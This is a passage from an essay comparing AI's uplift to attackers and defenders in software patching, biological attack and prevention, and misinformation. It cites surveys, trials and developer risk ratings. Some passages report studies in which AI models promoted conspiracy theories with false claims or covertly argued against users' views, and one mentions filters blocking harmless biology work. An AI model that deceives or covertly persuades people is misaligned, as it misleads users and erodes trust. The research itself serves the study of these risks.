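*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* calls firms with old software, too few security staff and slow updates "trailing-edge organizations". It cites a UK government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Some of the other businesses may update quickly without a written policy, since many phones and laptops install updates automatically. But in CrowdSec's data, attacks on 63 percent of the exploited flaws began within one week, so a two-week policy is too slow for most of those flaws.

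These organisations often suffer from flaws that already have a patch. In May 2017 a program called WannaCry spread through hundreds of thousands of computers, locked their files and caused more than $4 billion in losses. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used two months earlier. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom.

Large firms can also be slow to fix flaws. On 6 March 2017 the makers of a program used by the credit-reporting company Equifax announced a critical flaw in it. Equifax's staff began patching and thought they had finished within days, but they had missed an old web application. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax took another 76 days to notice. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans.

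Equifax relied on its employees to know what software each application was running. An audit years earlier had recommended an accurate inventory and automatic patching tools, but the company had not acted on the advice. Better AI for writing patches would not have helped, because Equifax already had the patch.

Many organisations that are slow to fix software flaws have so far escaped serious attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that there were too few skilled attackers to target everyone, and that attacks rarely earned enough to justify the effort. Even without finding new flaws, AI could remove this protection by making each attack cheaper and by turning published flaws into working exploits sooner. This is a 2025 prediction based on surveys and past attacks, and nobody has measured how many more slow firms suffer attacks because of AI.

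Defenders who search for more flaws could even harm these organisations for a while, because attackers may learn from each patch about a flaw they would never have found themselves. Someone who installs the patch the same day is safer, but an organisation that waits for months may be in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. If attackers use only a few of the flaws, the danger from any single one is small, but the total danger grows when the models find thousands.

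### What happens if a tenth of the flaws stay open

A calculation shows how much late fixes can matter. It is an illustration, not an estimate for any real program. Take the earlier example of software with ten flaws, where the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with a probability of 99 percent. If the defender fixes a share f of the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

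1 − (1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.99f))^10

| Share of found flaws that the defender fixes | Attacker has at least one usable flaw |
|---|---|
| 100% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

If both sides find only 10 percent of the flaws and the defender fixes all of those, the attacker has a 61 percent chance. The defender ends up slightly worse off than that if the search is nearly complete but only 90 percent of the known flaws are fixed.

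Here, a flaw counts as fixed only when the patch is installed on the machine under attack, so the same software can be in the top row of the table for one customer and the bottom row for another. The 12 percent figure from Project Glasswing shouldn't be used in the formula, because many of those reports concern minor flaws and an attacker may need several flaws to do any damage.

The result also assumes that the attacker searches as well as the defender. If the attacker finds only 10 percent of the flaws while the defender finds 99 percent and fixes 90 percent of those, the attacker's chance falls from 68 percent to about 10 percent. Slow fixing therefore does much less harm while defenders have better tools than attackers, which was the reasoning behind giving defenders Mythos Preview first.

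### How much of the delay better AI could remove

Better AI could shorten the delay before a patch comes out. Maintainers lose time because models overrate minor flaws and report the same flaw more than once. If maintainers could trust a model's reports and patches without hours of checking, much of the backlog would probably disappear. But AI ability isn't the only limit at this stage, since companies with paid staff and control of their own code patched flaws quickly with a weaker model.

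Once a patch is out, people and institutions cause almost all of the delay. Equifax and the victims of WannaCry had working patches available for about two months before the attacks, and a patch for React2Shell was available on the first day. Many organisations don't know which machines need the update, lack the staff to test it, can't interrupt their services to install it, or don't expect anyone to attack them. AI agents could track the machines and test the updates, but a company that ignores its own auditors may not use such agents.

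Premise 4 is therefore true for much volunteer-maintained software and for organisations that are slow to update, but not for software like Firefox, whose maker can fix flaws within weeks and send the new version straight to users. Attackers don't have to wait for a maintainer's approval or worry about breaking a hospital's computers, so any organisation that takes months to install a patch will remain slower than attackers, however good its AI is at finding flaws.

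## Biological attack, prevention and recovery

A software patch costs almost nothing to copy. In biology the attacker has that advantage, because a contagious disease makes its own copies, while people have to manufacture every dose of vaccine and give it to someone. This is the simplest reason to agree with Amodei, who expects defence to do worse in biology than in computer security. It applies only to contagious diseases, since a poison, for example, harms only the people it reaches directly.

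### The head start of a spreading disease

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people might each be able to start a pandemic. He argues that viruses can spread faster than anyone can distribute vaccines or drugs, which take months to make even if someone manages to develop them.

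Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020. Trials and production took up nearly all of the about 11 months before US regulators authorised it. A year after the first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any of them.

Governments and vaccine developers have since adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that interviews researchers about global problems, that even this would be much too slow. In the 100 days after scientists sequenced the Omicron variant of COVID-19, it infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States, and a deliberate release could spread faster. However, Omicron is a harsh test of the 100-day goal because it was unusually contagious and fairly mild, and people would presumably be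 more careful around a deadlier disease.

The harm done during a 100-day wait for a vaccine depends on how fast the disease spreads. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every four days, the total after 100 days would be over three billion, although growth would slow before then as fewer people were left to infect. If the number doubles every ten days, the total is about 100,000. Slowing the spread therefore makes the same vaccine far more useful.

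Attackers also face difficulties. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. He also thinks such a weapon would be useless to most governments, because it spreads slowly and can't be aimed. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious obstacles for novices. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began a biological weapons programme in 1990 with a trained virologist among its members, and as far as anyone knows its biological attacks killed nobody. Money and a trained scientist were not enough then, but the cult's failure is weaker evidence about today because biotechnology has become much cheaper and easier to use.

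### Defences that work against any pathogen

Vaccines are slow partly because each one has to match a particular disease. A country can put air cleaning, protective equipment and early detection in place before it knows which disease it will face, because these don't have to match a particular one.

These defences also don't have to stop every infection. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. The outbreak shrinks once defences block more than two thirds of those infections, because each person then infects fewer than one other. Two mediocre measures can be enough. If cleaner air halves the number of infections and masks prevent 40 percent of the rest, each person infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 others. Defenders of a computer network have much less room for error, because they may lose everything through one missed flaw. But the room for error in stopping an outbreak shrinks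 as diseases become more contagious. If each person would infect 15 others, as with measles, defences have to block more than 93 percent of infections.

Esvelt proposes three such defences:

- Early warning. Laboratories would regularly sequence all the genetic material in samples such as aircraft wastewater and look for anything that is growing exponentially, whether or not anyone has seen it before.
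- Protective equipment. Governments would stockpile comfortable, reusable respirators for the people who provide food, water, power, healthcare and policing, so that society keeps working during an outbreak.
- Germicidal light. Overhead lamps would use a short wavelength of ultraviolet light that kills viruses and bacteria but appears not to get through the outer layer of human skin and eyes.

The lamps would protect people who take no precautions, which matters if a disease spreads before anyone recognises the danger. They were the least proven of the three. When Esvelt wrote, laboratory tests had shown that the light kills pathogens within seconds, but nobody had measured how much it reduces the spread of disease among people. Few studies had examined its long-term safety. He thought the existing lamps alone would probably not contain something as contagious as measles.

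Early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. A response costs least while there are few cases, as with the fire ants at Auckland airport, but that is also when the evidence is weakest and a government has the most reason to wait.

### What prevention costs and what pandemics cost

In *Ecology and economics for pandemic prevention* (2020), Dobson, Pimm and colleagues compared the losses from COVID-19 with the total yearly cost of reducing deforestation, controlling the wildlife trade, making farms safer and catching outbreaks early. The table lists their totals with Esvelt's estimates and the cost of eradicating smallpox.

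| Item | Published estimate |
|---|---|
| Early warning of any exponentially spreading pathogen | About $2 billion a year |
| Protective equipment for essential workers, a seventh of the population | Less than $300 per person |
| Germicidal lamps, at 2022 prices | $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres |
| Preventing animal viruses from causing pandemics | $22 billion to $31 billion a year |
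| Final campaign against smallpox, 1967 to 1979 | About $300 million in total |
| Losses from COVID-19, as estimated in July 2020 | $8.1 trillion to $15.8 trillion |

In Dobson and colleagues' central case, COVID-19 cost $11.5 trillion, about 375 times a year of prevention. That comparison flatters prevention, because the world must pay for it every year and a pandemic on that scale is rare. They therefore calculated how much prevention would have to reduce the risk in order to pay for itself:

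required fall in the yearly chance of a pandemic = yearly cost of prevention ÷ loss from a pandemic

At a cost of $30.7 billion, the chance has to fall by 0.27 percentage points. If it starts at 1 percent a year, that is a reduction of about 27 percent. Under other assumptions, the required reduction ranged from 12 to 76 percent and was above 50 percent in only one case. *The costs and benefits of primary prevention*, a later study, also concluded that prevention costs a fraction of what cures cost.

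The calculation gives the reduction in risk at which prevention would pay for itself, but nobody has measured how much prevention would actually reduce the risk. However, the study's loss estimate was far too low. Its central case assumed about 590,000 deaths, and countries have since reported more than seven million. Even at the lower of the study's two values for a life, seven million deaths bring the total loss to about $43 trillion, and prevention would then pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 7 percent.

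Most of this spending would do nothing against an attack. The largest item, $19.4 billion a year, is for ending the trade in wild meat in China, which would not stop a terrorist from releasing a pathogen. The part that would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks is early detection and control, which Dobson and colleagues estimate would cost only $217 million to $279 million a year. That is much less than Esvelt's figure because it covers a smaller programme, aimed mainly at places where animal viruses are likely to infect people.

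Defences that work against any pathogen also prevent ordinary illness, and the savings could help pay for them. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the United States $300 billion in 2017, or about $2,000 per worker. If ten people work in 100 square metres, their infections cost about $20,000 a year, so lamps at 2022 prices would have to prevent between half and all of that loss to pay for themselves. That would be difficult, particularly because people also catch diseases at home. Esvelt expects employers to buy the lamps once cheaper versions exist, but he says the most promising kind would first have to become at least 50 times more efficient.

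#### Smallpox

Smallpox eradication is the best example of cheap defence. The final campaign cost about $300 million, and ending routine vaccination and treatment has since saved the world more than $1 billion a year. The campaign paid for itself within months, even without counting the lives it saved.

Smallpox was an easy target in several ways. It had no animal host, its symptoms were easy to recognise, and an effective vaccine had existed since the 1790s. The campaign didn't have to develop a vaccine in a hurry or face an opponent who could switch to another disease. Its success shows that defence against a contagious disease can cost extremely little compared with what it saves when there is plenty of time, but it provides little evidence about the first 100 days of an attack.

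#### Dividing the damage by the attacker's budget

The trillions lost to COVID-19 show what a defence against a pandemic is worth, not what it costs, as with the $10 attack and the $5 precaution. Dividing those losses by what a small laboratory might cost gives attackers an advantage of millions to one, but this is a poor cost ratio because it leaves out the cost of defence. The attacker's budget is also a guess, and it usually covers only a successful attempt.

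Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attempt costs $100,000, one attempt in 100 succeeds, and the successful one does $10 trillion of damage. The damage is 100 million times the cost of that attempt. But the 100 attempts together cost $10 million, and if $10 billion of defences would have stopped the successful one, prevention costs 1,000 times as much as attack. If those defences also saved $9 billion in ordinary illness, their net cost would be $1 billion and the ratio would fall to 100. Comparing the net cost of prevention with the cost of all the attempts can therefore still heavily favour the attacker, while giving a ratio a million times smaller than dividing the damage by the cost of one attempt.

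Nobody has published reliable figures for the attacker's costs, so we don't know whether premise 2 is true of preventing a biological attack. Prevention seems likely to cost more than any attack that could start a pandemic, because the attacker pays for one release and the defenders have to protect whole countries. The premise is clearly true of repair, since no amount of money brings back the dead. A vaccine that arrives after an outbreak has begun can protect only people the disease hasn't yet harmed.

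### Can AI help novices in the laboratory?

Premise 3 needs evidence about how much AI helps each side. On the harmful side, researchers have mainly studied novices, because the fear is that AI could replace years of training. The studies use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the dangerous work and compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Researchers call the difference in performance "uplift".

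Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare them. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

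*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of hands-on laboratory work by 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best AI models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

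Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. AI users tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

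The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, but it is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less convinced that it helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

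Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve people finished, so the success rate was as high as 41 percent among those with a workable plan, compared with 21 percent among all 56. The lower figure had made practical skill look like the main obstacle, and some people took the trial as proof that laboratory skill comes only with practice.

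Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several important mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, so a new trial might find more uplift. But the 29 people may have been more able than the rest, in which case better advice would help the rest less than the 41 percent suggests. The evidence that the models have improved comes from testing their advice, not from watching novices follow it.

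Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, likewise warn against relying on attackers' inexperience for protection. Both articles come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Esvelt co-founded, so they shouldn't count as independent support for his argument.

Automation could eventually make manual skill less important. In *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, Turner (2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved no living cells or animals. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work there.

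### How developers rate the danger

AI companies have become more worried than the laboratory trial alone would justify. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models would help novices make weapons. By September 2026, Anthropic had made a firmer judgement. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

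Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which expert teams used the model to write reports. Graders thought reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's rating but complains that the company hasn't said what score would have changed it.

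EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models High for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI uses this rating for models that could strengthen existing routes to severe harm. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found that the stronger model was highly capable but did not show a sudden jump in biology over earlier models.

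These ratings are decisions about when to add safeguards. A cautious company will give a model a high rating before anyone can show that it would help an attacker, so a rating is weaker evidence of danger than a trial. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and the ratings cover much stronger ones.

Trained scientists may also be a better group to study than novices. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Trained scientists already have the skills that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked, so AI might help them more, or help with different problems.

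### AI in vaccines, drugs and detection

For protection, AI has been most useful in design. In 2025 James Collins's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used AI to design new antibiotics, two of which worked against drug-resistant bacteria in mice, though they may not work as well in patients. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company's models are speeding up the development of new treatments, but gives no trial results.

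A drug from Insilico Medicine has gone further. The company used AI to find a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a drug for it, and chose its candidate in about 18 months. In a trial with 71 patients, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, breathing capacity improved slightly in those on the highest dose and declined in those on a placebo. The results were encouraging, but the trial was small, and they came out more than four years after Insilico had chosen the drug, with larger trials still needed.

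Vaccine trials can go much faster in a pandemic, when infections are common and governments pay for factories in advance. Even so, Moderna took only two days to design its COVID-19 vaccine, so cutting that to nothing with AI would have shortened the wait for the vaccine by less than 1 percent. AI would help more if it picked candidates that were less likely to fail in trials, or if it produced a vaccine against a whole family of viruses before an outbreak. It could also help to plan trials and run factories, but trials would still take time because researchers have to see whether vaccinated people stay healthy.

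AI has also improved disease forecasts. In 2025 researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Duke University described a language model that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions in American states one to three weeks ahead better than earlier methods did. They tested it on past data for a known disease. Spotting an unknown disease from its first few cases is harder and depends on someone collecting the samples.

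Prevention can also make an attacker's work harder. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues tested how well the screening of DNA orders detects those that encode AI-designed proteins, and the screening was then improved.

#### Safeguards and accidents

Measures that keep AI from attackers can also slow defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent because the filters were stopping harmless work. The public model still refuses sensitive work in virology, a subject vaccine researchers can hardly avoid, but approved biomedical organisations can apply for fuller access.

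Expanding protective research can also cause harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the amount of biological work and the number of people doing it. Most of that work will be beneficial, but more experiments by less experienced people also create more chances for accidents. A leak from one laboratory would probably spread more slowly than a deliberate release in several places, but it could still start an epidemic.

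### Which side AI helps first

None of these studies tested an AI system on both a harmful task and a matching protective one, so nobody has measured the threshold gap in biology. Attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A model that can explain why an experiment failed can help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, which suggests the gap is near zero for that kind of advice.

Defending may become harder than attacking at a later stage, when each side has to turn a design into something that works. A vaccine must be safe for billions of healthy people, a requirement that a weapon doesn't have to meet. But an attacker can't run open trials and may release something that fails. Premise 3 is therefore plausible for vaccines but unproven. It hardly applies to respirators and clean air, which need little or no AI.

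Premise 4 has the strongest support of the three if the attacker already has a working weapon and the defence is a new vaccine. A contagious disease spreads without approval or a factory, while the vaccines of 2020 and 2021 were slow to reach everyone even though they were designed almost immediately. Defences that work against any pathogen could be ready first, because governments can install them years before an attack. Whether governments do this depends on budgets and politics, much like a hospital's decision to install a software patch.

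Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties, and that publishing it could help an attacker. Developers therefore report some results in little detail and withhold others. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has a section on what the company redacted. Governments often classify information about their use of AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the hidden results are more alarming than the published ones. Bengio and colleagues also say it is unclear whether existing tests overstate or understate the risk.

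## Spreading false information and correcting it

False stories spread from person to person much as diseases do, and the people who correct them have to catch up. These stories do harm by distorting what people believe and whom they trust. AI makes convincing lies very easy to write, and convincing corrections equally easy, so it doesn't necessarily give liars an advantage.

### Ten times the effort

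In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote that refuting bullshit takes about ten times as much energy as producing it. According to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Brandolini had been reading a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman just before watching Silvio Berlusconi and a journalist attack each other on television. His remark, now called Brandolini's law, is premise 2 with an effort ratio of ten, though the number was part of a quip and not a measurement.

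The effort of making and correcting a false claim has four parts. Someone writes the claim, and someone else has to check whether it is true. The correction then has to reach the people who saw the claim and change the minds of those who believed it.

Writing a lie took little effort long before AI. AI matters more when spreading the lie takes a lot of writing, such as hundreds of fake news articles or long arguments with thousands of people. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) mentions reports of groups using AI to quickly produce content in many languages for influence operations.

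Checking claims now takes people less time too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), an AI model with web access checked 95,707 statements. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken a person about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. But AI checkers also make mistakes. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. It recommended a paper that the journal had retracted in 2017 and didn't mention the retraction.

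Brandolini's ratio also depends on whether people repeat the same lies or invent new ones. Fact-checkers need only one investigation to answer a rumour that a thousand people repeat, but they have to investigate each different rumour separately. AI makes inventing a lie nearly as easy as repeating one, so fact-checkers may get less use out of each investigation.

Cheaper writing and checking don't by themselves help anyone reach the right people or change their minds. Those two costs need separate evidence.

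### Changing minds

Psychologists used to doubt that evidence could do much to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether the evidence given to believers had just been too weak or too general. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it in a personalised conversation. A control group talked to the AI about an unrelated topic.

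The conversations reduced belief by about 20 percent, which would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Most participants didn't abandon their theory altogether, but a short conversation with a machine reduced their belief far more than Brandolini's law would suggest.

The study later needed correcting. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises an expression of concern that the journal *Science* published in 2026. The rules for excluding participants differed between the article and the analysis code, and a merging error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, released in September 2026, has 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The drop in belief is still about 20 percent and still lasts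 two months. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, extended the finding to beliefs deeply rooted in religious and ethnic prejudice. Three of the original researchers worked on it, so it is weaker confirmation than Nyhan's.

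*Just the Facts* (2026) examined why the conversations work. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI was trying to persuade them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message written for each person. Only telling the AI to argue without facts and evidence weakened the effect substantially. Single messages could make correction much easier, because people who would never agree to a debate might still read a paragraph, but the sender has to know what each person believes.

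### The same skill in the service of a lie

Costello and Pelrine's team came closest to a matched test of premise 3. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue either for it or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Rise when the AI argued for the theory | Fall when the AI argued against it |
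|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the difference between promoting and debunking was small enough to be due to chance. Of the three newer models in the table, two were better at promoting and one was better at debunking. If persuasion is a single skill that works for any conclusion, one would expect a threshold gap this close to zero.

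Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional fundraisers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. Each persuader had a text conversation with a stranger about a British policy issue. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, the debaters by 8.3 and the fundraisers by 6.9. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as the fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

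The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had been coached. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more.

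Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and how much people suspected their AI partner of lying was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A fact-checker with the same AI could make as many claims as a liar. If attackers have an advantage here, it must therefore come from something other than skill at arguing, such as being free to lie, reaching more people or being more trusted.

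#### What the truth costs

Being free to lie could be an advantage in persuasion, since an honest persuader can't invent a statistic to win an argument. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) summarises experiments in which the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but made no detectable difference to its debunking, which suggests that honest persuaders lose very little persuasive power when the facts are on their side. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory under this instruction, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it laid out the facts. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when the researchers told it to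 promote the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

This safeguard has two weaknesses. First, a model can mislead people with true statements, for example by listing suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanation, and the truthful GPT-4o still raised belief in the theories a little. Second, someone whose request GPT-5.2 refuses can use Grok 4 instead, and 82 percent of Grok 4's claims in favour of the theories were false.

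#### Undoing a false belief

After the experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the experiment with the unrestricted GPT-4o, this reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points more sceptical than when they started. The damage and the repair took about the same amount of work, one conversation each, so the ratio between them was roughly one instead of ten.

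These were unusually good conditions for a correction. It came immediately and reached everyone who had been misled, and the AI knew exactly which false claims they had heard. Outside a laboratory, someone would first have to find the people who had been misled.

People were also more cautious about what they would post than about what they believed. After a debunking conversation, the share who would probably post something in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably post something against it rose by 22. Conversations promoting the theory had much smaller effects on posting. A correction may therefore spread further than a lie that people half believe, though participants only wrote mock posts and said how likely they were to share them.

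### Reaching people

All these experiments paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested an AI that had to wait for a relevant conversation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

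Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single open conversation with a chatbot moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because people can refuse to argue openly with a chatbot. If only 5 percent of a population agreed to do so, the average shift across everyone would be about one point, the same as from covertly arguing with the whole population for eight weeks.

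A one-point shift could still decide a close election if a company did this to tens of millions of users, but only someone who controls a popular chatbot could try it. Debunking faces the same obstacle as open persuasion, since committed believers are probably the least likely to start a conversation with a debunking bot.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting people to listen. They thought ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand. Saving a quarter to a half is useful, but AI has cut the cost of writing by far more.

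Persuasion also takes more effort because its effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Anyone who wants to change opinions for long, whether with true claims or false ones, has to keep talking to the same people.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were persuasive outside studies, the effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already transformed elections, but it is weaker evidence about small or hidden campaigns, which are hard to detect even when they succeed.

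#### A flood of songs

Music streaming offers a rough test of whether content that is cheap to produce wins an audience. AI songs compete for attention much as false information does. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, meaning someone faked listeners to collect royalties. If the fraud rate is still that high, real people listening to AI music account for less than half a percent of all streams.

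AI tracks get few listeners on Deezer partly because the company detects them automatically, labels them and keeps them out of its recommendations. It also doesn't pay for fraudulent streams. New songs compete with decades of popular music, though, and most human musicians who upload a song find few listeners too. Nobody knows how popular the AI tracks would be if Deezer recommended them. Deezer sells its detection technology, and its figures can't include AI tracks that it fails to detect.

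Listeners cannot replace the detector, because 97 percent of people in a survey for Deezer failed to tell two AI songs from a human one. Wendel (2026) adds in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 74 percent of streaming users don't think they have fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's data suggest that 57 percent do. A central filter works here because one company controls what its users see first. Nobody has that control over private messages, where friends can pass on a rumour without a platform checking it.

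### Corrections that arrive late

Some platforms ask users to write the corrections. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone who joins the Community Notes programme can propose a note on a misleading post, but the note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. This rule keeps out many partisan notes, but it also delays corrections, and most proposed notes never appear.

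Isaac Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that attaching a note to a post reduced subsequent reposts by about 46 percent, but reduced reposts over the post's whole life by only about 12 percent. These figures imply that roughly three quarters of the reposting a post would get without a note happens before the note appears. If notes appeared after only a quarter of that reposting, the same 46 percent effect would cut total reposts by about 35 percent, almost three times the current reduction.

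AI can write Community Notes immediately, and X began letting AI programs propose them in 2025. But people still have to rate each note, so faster writing removes only part of the delay. AI-written software patches face a similar delay because volunteers must approve them. X could let AI do the rating too, but users may trust the notes because people with opposing views approved them.

Correcting false information may not have to wait until the facts are established. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested AI conversations about events such as the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events, even though investigators and journalists had not yet assembled much evidence against the theories. People who had discussed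 the first attempt with the AI also seemed more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the second attempt on Trump's life, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

Even an official correction can fail to reach the people who need it. McIntosh and Agrawal count 94 citations of the retracted soy paper, 19 of them after the retraction. Some of those 19 may cite it as an example of bad research, but ChatGPT's recommendation shows that a falsehood can return years after the work of refuting it is done. This supports premise 4 more than any gap in AI's abilities does, because the correction existed and the delay was in getting people to notice it and AI systems to reflect it.

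### When people stop believing real evidence

Suppose viewers can't tell real videos from fake ones, and 1 percent of the videos they see are fake. If they believed every video, they would be right 99 percent of the time. If half were fake, they would be right only half the time, and they would have as much reason to doubt a genuine recording of a crime as an invented one. Forgers would therefore make real evidence less useful even if nobody believed their fakes.

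Dishonest people can exploit this doubt. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a real recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photo of a Kamala Harris rally. Many other people had filmed the same crowd, so journalists could refute him within hours. A victim who has the only recording of a private conversation can't use other recordings to refute such a claim.

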